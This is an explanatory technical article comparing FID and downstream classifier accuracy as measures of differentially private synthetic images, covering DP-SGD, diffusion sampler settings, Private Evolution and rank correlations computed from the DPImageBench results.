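# FID and Classifier Accuracy as Measures of Differentially Private Synthetic Images

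## Private image generation and the two scores

Differentially private image synthesis produces artificial images that resemble a sensitive collection, such as medical scans or photographs of faces, under a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Researchers usually judge the artificial images by two scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the synthetic images as a group are from the real ones, and lower is better. Downstream accuracy is the share of real test images that a classifier labels correctly after training only on synthetic images. The two scores sometimes rank methods differently, and either can be good even when the images have a serious fault.

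Public data is often a poor substitute for sensitive images. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, gives an example from speech, where contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research data set sound more alike, and censor themselves more, than the assistant's actual users. The real records are better material, but using them directly puts the people in them at risk. Releasing only a model trained on the images does not remove that risk. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point to an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system.

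Synthetic images are attractive because they are ordinary image files. A hospital could share them with outside researchers, who could train models or compute statistics with their usual tools. But the generator needs a privacy guarantee, because one that had memorised its training set would reproduce it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) also warn in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of private image generators, that attackers may infer facts about the training images from synthetic ones.

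### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised algorithm, here the whole procedure that turns private images into a generator. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, according to the US standards institute NIST. The definition starts from two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single entry: one image with its label is present in one and absent from the other. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

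Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding one photograph to the training data can raise the probability of any event, such as the generator producing a face with a particular scar, to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a weak formal guarantee, but it bounds the worst case, and typical leakage may be far smaller.

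δ allows a small chance that the bound fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Gong and colleagues set it to 1/(N log N), which is about one in 600,000 for 55,000 images. The guarantee applies to individual images, so someone with twenty photographs in the collection has less protection than the stated ε suggests.

Seven of the twelve methods in Gong and colleagues' benchmark obtain the guarantee, wholly or in part, through DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly computes how the training error would change with each of the model's parameters (the gradient) and nudges the parameters the other way. One step of DP-SGD, in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it, goes as follows:

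1. Draw a random sample of the private images, each entering with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each image in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L, the expected sample size.
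5. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

Clipping ensures that one image can shift the sum by at most C. The noise has a scale of σC, so σ controls how well the noise hides whether that image was included.

In a model with a million parameters and σ = 4, the noise vector has a length of about 4,000C, while the sum of L clipped gradients can be no longer than L·C. The sample must therefore contain thousands of images before the signal in a single step can match the noise. Gong and colleagues note that diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, usually use small training batches and oversized networks, and that both choices hurt performance under DP-SGD.

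Averaging over many steps makes the signal clearer, but each step uses the private images again, so the privacy loss accumulates. An accounting method converts q, σ and the number of steps into a final ε. This ε is an upper bound, and a better accounting method lowers it without changing the training. For 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with their own method, compared with about 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

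Once training ends, sampling images from the generator causes no further privacy loss. This follows from the post-processing property, which *Lecture 3*, a set of university notes on differential privacy, proves as follows. Let f be any operation on the finished generator that does not use the private images again, such as drawing 60,000 pictures from it. For any set S of results, let T be the set of generators for which f gives a result in S. The result is in S exactly when the generator is in T, and the privacy guarantee already bounds the probability of T. The property also holds when f makes random choices, as sampling does. An organisation can therefore publish a million synthetic images at the same ε as ten, or publish the generator itself. Using the private images again to pick out the best samples would cause further privacy loss.

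Private Evolution is an alternative to DP-SGD that trains no model. A public model generates candidate images, and each private image counts as one vote for the candidate most similar to it. The method adds noise to the vote counts, and the public model then produces variations on the candidates with the most votes. Post-processing also covers this last step, because the model receives only the noisy counts.

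### How to compute FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from fake ones. The calculation works for images from any source:

1. Feed the real images to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the public photograph collection ImageNet. For each image, record the 2,048 numbers in the last pooling layer, just before the network names a class. These are the Inception features.
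2. Do the same for the synthetic images. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000, and Gong and colleagues use 60,000.
3. For each set, compute the mean μ of the feature vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
4. With the subscript r for real and s for synthetic, compute

FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the covariances and is zero when they are equal. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. FID is the square of the Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions with these means and covariances.

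Real features need not be Gaussian. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", and chose the Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy for a given mean and covariance, which means it assumes the least beyond them. Two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance therefore have an FID of 0, even if their feature distributions differ in other ways. Estimating the mean and covariance takes a lot of data, since a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. FID estimates from few images are biased, so FIDs computed from different numbers of images are hard to compare.

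The original evidence for FID came from tests in which Heusel and colleagues degraded photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, including blur, black rectangles and a swirl. FID rose with each increase in damage, while the older Inception Score, which doesn't use real images, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. One of the six tests replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet photographs, which were realistic but showed the wrong subjects. FID rose in that test too, so it is sensitive to content as well as realism, at least where the Inception features suit the images, which is doubtful for handwritten digits.

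### How to compute downstream accuracy

Measuring downstream accuracy requires labelled synthetic images. The generator normally produces images for one specified class at a time, so an image generated for the class "7" is labelled "7". The evaluator trains an ordinary image classifier only on these labelled images, then measures the share of real test images it classifies correctly. These test images must not have been used to make the generator. The result also depends on which classifier is used and when its training is stopped.

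Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, gave the measure one of its names and counted at least four earlier groups that had arrived at the idea independently. Their version replaces every image in the real training set with a synthetic image of the same class, so the two training sets differ only in their images. They reasoned that a generator that captured the real distribution could replace the real data in any task, so if a classifier trained on the synthetic images does worse than one trained on the real images, the generator has failed to capture some of that distribution.

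Ravuri and Vinyals state explicitly that low classifier accuracy indicates a poor generator, but high accuracy does not establish a good one. They describe a generator that returns a true image with some probability and otherwise returns noise unlike any real image. A classifier trained on its output can still label the whole real test set correctly, because no test image resembles the noise. Accuracy also measures only whether the top answer is right, so a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 1.0. A generator that had memorised its training set would score exactly as well as the real data. FID also fails to penalise memorisation, but a meaningful DP guarantee protects against it.

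Each score needs a reference point. For accuracy, the reference is a classifier trained on the real images, which in Gong and colleagues' tests got 99.7% right on MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes) but only 74.6% on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs, a hundred classes). Random guessing would get 10% right on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-100. The ideal FID is 0, but even real images score above that because two finite samples never have quite the same mean and covariance. Ravuri and Vinyals measured an FID of 1.61 for real ImageNet pictures at 128 by 128 pixels.

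### Precision and recall

A generator can fail by producing images that look wrong, or by producing good images that cover only part of the real collection. Both failures tend to raise FID, so FID alone does not distinguish them. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) therefore proposed two scores instead of one. Roughly, precision is the share of synthetic images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced.

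Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues introduced the version now in common use in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They place equal numbers of real and synthetic images in a feature space, normally 50,000 of each. They then draw a sphere around each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to its third-nearest real neighbour, so the spheres are small where real images are dense and large where they are sparse. Precision is the fraction of synthetic images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the synthetic images. Gong and colleagues describe a simpler rule for their benchmark, in which an image counts as matched if the nearest image in the other set lies within a fixed distance.

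Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several configurations of StyleGAN, a generator of faces, and found two with almost the same FID but very different faults. One made high-quality faces with limited variety, and the other made varied faces, nearly all of them visibly broken. FID put a great deal of weight on variety in that comparison. The researchers also found cases where FID put too little weight on it. For the ImageNet classes "lemon" and "broccoli", another generator had a good FID despite very low recall. Pictures of lemons vary little to begin with, so a generator can miss most of that variation and still produce images close to the real ones in feature space.

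### An example with one feature

A toy example shows exactly what the two scores miss. Suppose each image has a single feature instead of 2,048, and the real images fall into two equally common classes. The feature follows a Gaussian with mean −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with variance 0.25 in both. The best possible classifier puts its boundary at 0, two standard deviations from each class mean, and classifies 97.7% of real images correctly.

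FID pools the classes. The pooled mean is 0 and the variance is 1.25, with 0.25 coming from variation within each class and 1 from the distance between the classes.

**Shuffled labels.** Suppose the synthetic images are the real ones with their labels reassigned at random. The pooled mean and variance don't depend on the labels, so pooled FID is 0. Precision and recall are also perfect, since every synthetic image is identical to a real one. But the labels now carry no information about the images, so a classifier trained on them can do no better than chance, 50%. Computing FID separately for each class would reveal the problem, because each synthetic class now has mean 0 and variance 1.25, and its distance from the corresponding real class is 1 + (√1.25 − √0.25)² ≈ 1.38.

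**Classes moved apart.** Now keep the labels correct and move the synthetic classes out to −3 and +3, leaving the variance within each at 0.25. The pooled mean is still 0, but the pooled variance is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, so

FID = 1.25 + 9.25 − 2√(1.25 × 9.25) ≈ 3.7.

Each synthetic class is now an exaggeration of the real one. If a real class ends two standard deviations from its centre, only about 2% of the synthetic images fall inside a real class. But a classifier trained on them still puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the classes, and classifies 97.7% of real images correctly, which is the best any generator could achieve. Accuracy depends on the synthetic images only through the boundary the classifier learns from them, so faults that leave the boundary in place don't affect it.

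FID and classifier accuracy do even worse at detecting a collapsed generator. Suppose the generator produces only two images, one per class, at −1 and +1. The pooled variance is 1, and FID is (√1.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.014. A classifier with its boundary midway between the two images again reaches 97.7% accuracy. Precision is perfect and recall is practically zero, so recall is the only one of the four measures that shows the loss of all variety within each class. Ravuri and Vinyals mention earlier work that used downstream accuracy as an approximate measure of recall, an approximation that fails completely in this case.

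The toy example's FID of 3.7 comes from a single feature, so it cannot be compared with published FIDs, which combine 2,048 features on their own scale. A collapse that raises FID by 0.014 in one feature would raise it by more across many. Real classes also have irregular boundaries, so collapse would usually lower accuracy too. As in the toy example, though, pooled FID on real images does not use labels, and accuracy reflects only the boundary between classes.

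### How standard the pair is

Gong and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluated their own private image generators in thirteen papers. The privacy budgets ranged from 0.1 to 85, but the researchers agreed much more closely on what to measure.

| Measure | Papers that report it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Downstream accuracy | 13 |
| FID | 11 |
| Inception Score, alongside FID | 2 |
| Precision and recall | 0 |

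Gong and colleagues write that every paper uses FID, but their table lists no fidelity measure for two early methods, DP-MERF and DP-NTK. FID and classifier accuracy are still close to universal, and readers have few other measures for comparing private generators across papers. The benchmark adds precision, recall and two further measures, one that responds to copying of the training images and one that responds to human preference. Gong and colleagues criticize FID and the Inception Score for handling both poorly.

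Researchers still use FID and classifier accuracy together partly out of convention. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025) present Sim-PE, a form of Private Evolution that draws its candidate images from simulators such as graphics renderers. They say they chose the two measures because they are the most widely used in the field, and because they are complementary, since FID reflects how close the whole distributions are, while accuracy is sensitive to outliers and to samples near the boundary between classes. They add that a good score on one need not come with a good score on the other, which is why the best method by FID is often not the best by accuracy.

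## One diffusion model sampled in two ways

When FID favours one generator and accuracy favours another, the generators usually differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell why the measures disagree. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) provides a much cleaner comparison by training a diffusion model with DP-SGD and generating images from the same weights with different sampler settings. One group of settings gave the lowest FID, and another gave the highest downstream accuracy.

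On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the FID-tuned sampler reached an FID of 61.9, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on its images classified 71.9% of real test digits correctly. The accuracy-tuned sampler had a worse FID of 104, but a CNN trained on its images reached 86.3% accuracy. The CNN trained on the images with the better FID therefore made about twice as many mistakes. Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, showed the same pattern. The FID-tuned sampler had an FID of 78.4 and a CNN accuracy of 57.0%, while the accuracy-tuned sampler had an FID of 128 and a CNN accuracy of 72.3%.

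These 2022 results come from a small network (1.75 million parameters) trained without public data. Sampling causes no further privacy loss, so both sets of images have the same ε. Choosing the settings by comparison with real images does cause some privacy loss, which Dockhorn and colleagues call small and do not count.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model relies on a denoiser, a network that receives a noisy picture x and its noise level t (a standard deviation) and estimates the clean picture underneath. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 80, which swamps pixel values between −1 and 1, and works down through 1,000 levels to t = 0.002. If d is the denoiser's estimate at level t, the simplest step to the next level t′ is

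x′ = d + (t′/t)(x − d).

The difference x − d is the estimated noise, and the step keeps a fraction t′/t of it. Steps at high t determine the overall shape before steps at low t add the details. This procedure is the deterministic version of the DDIM sampler, in which the starting noise determines the final image. The stochastic version moves twice as far towards d at each step, then adds fresh noise to return to roughly the right noise level.

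With a perfect denoiser and tiny steps, deterministic and stochastic sampling would produce the same distribution of images. A real denoiser makes errors, which accumulate in deterministic sampling. Stochastic sampling adds fresh noise that partly wipes them out, and later steps redo what the noise erased. This matters more with DP-SGD because it produces a poor denoiser. At ε = 0.2, the noise vector that Dockhorn and colleagues added at each training step was about 27 times as long as the longest possible sum of 4,096 clipped gradients, and at ε = 10 it was about 0.8 times as long.

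Both sets of images came from the Churn sampler, which Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, designed for models without privacy noise. Each step has two parts:

1. If t lies between S_min and S_max, add fresh noise until the level reaches (1 + γ)t. Here γ is S_churn divided by the number of steps, with a maximum of about 0.41.
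2. Run the denoiser on this noisier picture and take a deterministic step from (1 + γ)t down to the next level in the schedule, using a second run of the denoiser to correct the step.

S_churn controls how much noise the sampler replaces, and S_min and S_max set the range of noise levels at which it does so. The sampler is deterministic when S_churn = 0. S_noise multiplies the standard deviation of the fresh noise. Karras and colleagues found that too much churn gradually removes detail from the images. They suspect that denoisers remove slightly too much noise because training on squared error pulls their estimates towards an average. To compensate, they set S_noise just above 1.

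Dockhorn and colleagues also tuned a guidance weight, w. Guidance runs the denoiser with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference, so an image labelled "7" comes out as a more typical 7. In their tables, w = 0 seems to mean no exaggeration. (Their printed formula would make w = 0 ignore the label altogether, which cannot be right for images that train a classifier to 98% accuracy.)

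### The settings and the scores

Dockhorn and colleagues found the best settings by grid search. S_noise was 1 for every sampler except the accuracy-tuned ones at ε = 0.2, for which it was 1.005.

| Data set | ε | Tuned for | w | S_churn | S_min to S_max | FID | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | FID | 1 | 200 | 0.01 to 50 | 61.9 | 71.9% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | accuracy | 0.125 | 10 | 0.2 to 10 | 104 | 86.3% |
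| MNIST | 1 | FID | 0 | 100 | 0.05 to 50 | 23.4 | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1 | accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0.1 to 50 | 35.5 | 95.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | FID | 0.25 | 50 | 0.05 to 50 | 5.01 | 97.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0.025 to 50 | 6.65 | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | FID | 2 | 150 | 0.02 to 10 | 78.4 | 57.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | accuracy | 0.125 | 5 | 0.02 to 80 | 128 | 72.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | FID | 1 | 50 | 0.025 to 50 | 37.8 | 73.6% |
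| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0.025 to 50 | 51.4 | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | FID | 0.25 | 25 | 0.2 to 50 | 18.6 | 84.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0.1 to 50 | 19.1 | 86.2% |

The two samplers for MNIST at ε = 0.2 differ greatly in how much noise they add during sampling. With 1,000 steps, the FID-tuned sampler (S_churn = 200) raises the noise level by 20% each time it adds noise before a denoising step, while the accuracy-tuned sampler (S_churn = 10) raises it by 1%, so the FID-tuned sampler adds about 22 times as much variance. It also adds noise over a wider range of levels, which by the schedule's formula covers about 840 of the 1,000 steps, compared with about 410 for the accuracy-tuned sampler.

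### Why the gap narrows

The accuracy gap on MNIST falls from 14.4 percentage points at ε = 0.2 to 1.9 at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 10. On Fashion-MNIST it falls from 15.3 to 5.8 to 1.3 at the same values of ε. The FID gap also shrinks, from 42 to 12 to 1.6 on MNIST and from 50 to 14 to 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

A better denoiser needs less correction, which probably explains most of this. Karras and colleagues saw the same pattern without any privacy noise. On CIFAR-10, churn greatly improved the FID of an older model, but once they had improved the training, any churn made FID worse. On ImageNet, which is more varied, better training reduced the best amount of churn, but not to zero. In the private models, the S_churn value that minimised FID fell from 200 to 100 to 50 on MNIST as ε rose, and from 150 to 50 to 25 on Fashion-MNIST. The value that maximised accuracy stayed at 5 or 10 throughout,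 so the gap closes because the FID-tuned settings move towards the accuracy-tuned ones.

How fast the gap narrows is less certain. Dockhorn and colleagues trained the ε = 0.2 models with a different weighting of noise levels, so more than ε changed between 0.2 and 1. They also searched S_churn up to 200 at ε = 0.2 but only up to 100 at the larger budgets. The FID-tuned MNIST sampler at ε = 1 used the maximum of 100, so a wider search might have found a larger gap there. MNIST accuracy is also close to its ceiling. The CNN trained on the FID-tuned images made about 1.4 times as many errors at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, so the relative gap in errors on MNIST stopped shrinking after ε = 1.

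On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, there may be no trade-off between FID and accuracy. Stochastic DDIM, which has none of the Churn sampler's settings, got an FID of 17.4 and an accuracy of 86.2%. That beats the FID-tuned Churn sampler on both scores and ties the accuracy-tuned one on accuracy.

### Did the FID-tuned sampler lose diversity?

Dockhorn and colleagues write that the FID-tuned sampler does poorly on accuracy at ε = 0.2 "arguably because its settings sacrifice sample diversity" in exchange for image quality. They refer readers to pages of sample images but report no recall or other direct measure of diversity. Their closest measurement is CNN accuracy for each digit, which fell by similar amounts for most digits as ε shrank. They conclude from this that the model covers all the modes of the data. But a model can produce every digit in only a few styles each, and they report these accuracies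 for each ε without separating the samplers.

The explanation is most convincing for guidance. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a study of diversity in diffusion sampling without privacy noise, describes guidance as concentrating images around the dominant modes and suppressing the rarer ones. At ε = 0.2, the FID-tuned samplers used guidance weights of 1 and 2, compared with 0.125 for the accuracy-tuned ones. These are the two cases where FID tuning lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

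It is less convincing for churn, because work on non-private models mostly suggests that churn increases diversity. *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024), which studies close relatives of diffusion models, found that stochastic sampling increased diversity at every guidance level. *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), a survey of diffusion models, states that a higher S_churn can increase diversity while reducing detail.

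Two experiments with the private models test the effect of churn. In the first, Dockhorn and colleagues compared stochastic with deterministic DDIM. The deterministic version had an FID between 13% and 78% higher, but CNN accuracy never differed by more than half a point. Fresh noise can therefore improve FID a great deal without hurting accuracy, although some of the FID difference may come from coarser steps, since the deterministic version used 50 steps and the stochastic one used 1,000. Around t = 1, stochastic DDIM adds about as much noise per step as S_churn = 10 does, so this comparison shows only that light churn doesn't hurt accuracy.

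In the MNIST pair at ε = 1, both samplers have w = 0 and, apart from a small difference in S_min, differ only in S_churn (100 against 10). With the heavier churn, FID was a third lower and accuracy was 1.9 points lower. So heavy churn probably lowers accuracy somewhat, perhaps because it blurs details that distinguish similar digits. That would be a loss of information in each image rather than a loss of variety across images. Guidance is therefore the more likely cause of most of the 15-point drops, though no pair in the table varies guidance alone.

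Lost variety also tends to raise FID, so if the FID-tuned sampler did give up diversity, its gain in image quality must have lowered FID by more than the lost diversity raised it. This is plausible at ε = 0.2, where the images are poor to begin with and have a lot of room to improve.

Wrong labels could also lower accuracy. If more of the FID-tuned images showed a digit other than the one on their label, the CNN would learn worse boundaries, but pooled FID would not reflect these errors, as in the toy example with shuffled labels. Stronger guidance should make such errors rarer, so this explanation is less likely at ε = 0.2. Labelling both sets with a classifier trained on real digits could test it.

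Measuring precision and recall for each sampler, within each class and with equal numbers of images, would show whether Dockhorn and colleagues' diversity explanation is right. If it is, the FID-tuned images should have higher precision and lower recall, and if their recall is equal or higher, the explanation is wrong. Repeating the measurement while varying only w, then only S_churn, would separate their effects. This would need no new training. The grid search at ε = 0.2 already covered all 48 combinations of six guidance weights and eight churn values, but the published tables give only the best-scoring ones.

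### Later private studies

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues, 2023) cites the two samplers as an example of FID and accuracy supporting different conclusions, and notes that how to combine the two scores is not obvious. The paper's own model, pretrained on public ImageNet images, reached an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7 for Dockhorn and colleagues. If better denoisers need less churn, the trade-off should be milder in models like the pretrained one.

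*RAPID* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the sampler for three private diffusion methods, including the one from 2022, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Switching from DDIM to PNDM raised FID by 7% to 14% in every case but did not change the methods' ranking. The paper gives no classifier accuracy for this comparison because the faces had no class labels. With DDIM, it also reports coverage, a measure similar to recall that gives the share of real images with at least one synthetic image in their immediate neighbourhood.

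A private generator can have a better FID than another but produce much less varied images, as measured by coverage. On 32-by-32-pixel faces at ε = 10, the 2022 method had an FID of 29.8 and a coverage of 0.55. DP-LDM, a private diffusion model with public pre-training, had a worse FID of 38.0 but a coverage of 0.98. Jiang and colleagues also found that privately training a larger fraction of the sampling steps in their own method worsened FID and slightly improved coverage. Neither result isolates the sampler's effect, because the trained weights also differ, but both make the diversity explanation more believable.

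In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026), the sampler uses the private images for a short block of steps before a publicly trained denoiser finishes the image, so changing the sampler can change ε as well as the images. With the smallest private block, at ε of 0.3 or less, increasing the rounds of added noise from three to nine cut FID from 45.7 to 30.4. With larger blocks, at ε of 6 or more, three rounds gave the best FID. As with churn in the 2022 models, adding more noise during sampling helped FID most when privacy was strictest. But heavy churn in the 2022 models improved FID while lowering classifier accuracy, so the lower FID alone is weak evidence that the images from nine rounds would train a better classifier.

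## Thirteen private generators ranked by both scores

The two samplers in the 2022 study shared one set of weights, so any difference in their scores could come only from the sampling. Comparisons between whole methods are harder to interpret because each paper tends to use its own networks, public data and classifiers. Gong and colleagues removed much of this variation in DPImageBench, which runs twelve private generators and one variant under a common protocol. At ε = 10, FID and downstream accuracy rank the thirteen in nearly the same order on CIFAR-10, but in clearly different orders on satellite images and faces. Private Evolution (PE) causes much of the difference, because its images often have a good FID but classifiers trained on them perform poorly.

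### The common protocol

The benchmark treats seven data sets as private. MNIST contains digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes, such as forest and river. CelebA contains celebrities' faces, which the classifier sorts by gender, and Camelyon contains images of lymph node tissue with or without cancer. Gong and colleagues shrank the larger images to 32 by 32 pixels and generated 60,000 synthetic images per method and data set. They used noisy scores on held-out private images to choose which saved version of each classifier to test.

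The methods differ mainly in where they add noise and whether they use public images:

- DP-MERF and DP-NTK summarise the private images as an average feature vector, add noise to it, and train a generator to match it. DP-Kernel makes a similar comparison but adds the noise to the training loss.
- DP-GAN and GS-WGAN are private versions of GANs.
- DPDM is the diffusion model from Dockhorn and colleagues. DP-FETA first trains the same kind of model on noisy averages of private images, which teach it rough outlines and colours.
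- PDP-Diffusion, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, pretrains a diffusion model on ImageNet and then fine-tunes it with DP-SGD. PrivImage does the same with only the 5% of ImageNet that best matches the private images.
- DP-LDM and DP-LoRA also pretrain on ImageNet, but their diffusion models work on compressed images, and they fine-tune only some of the parameters. The thirteenth row, DP-LDM (SD), is a variant that works directly on pixels. "SD" stands for standard diffusion here, not Stable Diffusion.
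- PE trains nothing and selects from the outputs of a public model.

The diffusion models have 3.8 million parameters each, and most of the GAN generators are about the same size, but the comparison is not entirely even. PE, PDP-Diffusion, PrivImage and the three DP-LDM and DP-LoRA rows use ImageNet, while the other seven methods use no public images. PE also uses an existing public model with 270 million parameters, about seventy times as many as the generators the benchmark trains.

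### How far the two rankings agree

The table gives both scores at ε = 10 for three of the data sets, ordered by FID on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | CelebA FID | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 9.2 | 75.3% | 45.3 | 32.7% | 22.0 | 74.2% |
| PrivImage | 13.1 | 78.4% | 2.3 | 97.8% | 11.3 | 92.0% |
| PDP-Diffusion | 18.4 | 70.1% | 3.8 | 97.4% | 8.1 | 94.0% |
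| DP-LDM (SD) | 19.8 | 69.9% | 18.7 | 94.4% | 24.1 | 89.1% |
| DP-LoRA | 27.8 | 77.2% | 95.4 | 97.1% | 32.2 | 92.0% |
| DP-LDM | 47.4 | 64.8% | 99.1 | 95.5% | 40.4 | 92.4% |
| DPDM | 110.1 | 36.8% | 4.4 | 97.7% | 28.8 | 91.8% |
| DP-FETA | 114.0 | 43.3% | 3.4 | 98.1% | 24.8 | 94.2% |
| DP-GAN | 138.7 | 30.5% | 30.3 | 92.7% | 31.7 | 89.2% |
| DP-Kernel | 161.4 | 25.1% | 38.9 | 93.6% | 128.8 | 83.7% |
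| GS-WGAN | 194.4 | 21.3% | 47.7 | 75.3% | 290.0 | 61.5% |
| DP-MERF | 214.1 | 29.0% | 106.3 | 81.3% | 147.9 | 81.2% |
| DP-NTK | 346.9 | 28.2% | 69.2 | 91.3% | 227.8 | 64.2% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. Rank the n methods from best to worst by each score, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. When there are no ties, the correlation is

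ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On CIFAR-10 the squared rank differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/2184 ≈ 0.91. Gong and colleagues do not report this correlation or those below, which are calculated here from the benchmark's published tables.

The CIFAR-10 correlation overstates how interchangeable the two scores are. The six generators that use ImageNet take the top six places by both scores. The worst FID and accuracy among them are 47.4 and 64.8%, while the best among the other seven are 110.1 and 43.3%. Any two sensible measures would separate these groups, and that alone produces a high correlation. Among the top six, which are the ones a user would choose between, ρ is only about 0.54. Two random rankings of six items would agree at least that well about one time in seven.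 PE has the lowest FID of the six but is third by accuracy, and DP-LoRA is fifth by FID but second by accuracy.

EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 have eleven rows in the next table because the calculation leaves out DP-LoRA and PrivImage. The last column repeats the calculation without PE.

| Data set | Rows | ρ | ρ without PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
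| Camelyon | 13 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| EuroSAT | 11 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| MNIST | 13 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 13 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Removing PE raises the correlation by at least 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, EuroSAT and CelebA. Removing it makes little difference on the two CIFAR sets, where PE does well by both scores, and slightly lowers the correlation on Camelyon, where PE does badly by both. On MNIST, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA affect the correlation more than PE does. Their very poor FIDs come largely from a difference in image size. Without them, the MNIST correlation is 0.89.

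These correlations are rough, since swapping a few ranks can change them by several hundredths. The published tables list identical values for DP-FETA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 across all six fidelity measures, which looks like a copying error. They also give two different FIDs for DP-NTK on CelebA, 227.8 in one table and 346.6 in another. Using the higher value lowers the CelebA correlation by less than 0.01.

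In the 2022 diffusion study, the gap between the two samplers narrowed as ε grew, but a looser privacy budget did not bring the two rankings of methods closer together. In their Sim-PE paper, Lin and colleagues reprint the benchmark's scores at ε = 1 and ε = 10 for every row except DP-FETA. On those twelve rows, the correlation on MNIST is 0.62 at ε = 1 and 0.56 at ε = 10, and on CelebA it is 0.71 and 0.61. The rankings probably differ because of differences between the methods rather than because of the noise.

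### How private images vote in Private Evolution

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, introduced PE, which needs only two operations from the public model: generating a random image, and generating a variation of a given image. It works as follows:

1. Generate a starting set of random candidates.
2. Convert every candidate and every private image into a feature vector. For each private image, find the nearest candidate and give that candidate one vote. In practice, the method makes several variations of each candidate and measures the distance to their average, because the candidate's variations are what will survive into the next round.
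3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every vote count, and apply a threshold so that counts consisting only of noise mostly drop out.
4. Draw candidates at random in proportion to their noisy counts, so that popular ones can appear several times.
5. Replace the drawn candidates with variations of them, and return to step 2.

For labelled data, the method runs separately for each class. In the forest run, for example, only private forest images vote, and every image produced has the label "forest".

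Each private image casts one vote per round, so adding or removing it changes one count by 1. T rounds with noise σ have the same privacy loss as one round with noise σ/√T. The benchmark uses eight rounds, equivalent to one round with about a third of the noise. Unlike in DP-SGD, the noise does not grow with the number of model parameters, so PE can use a very large model.

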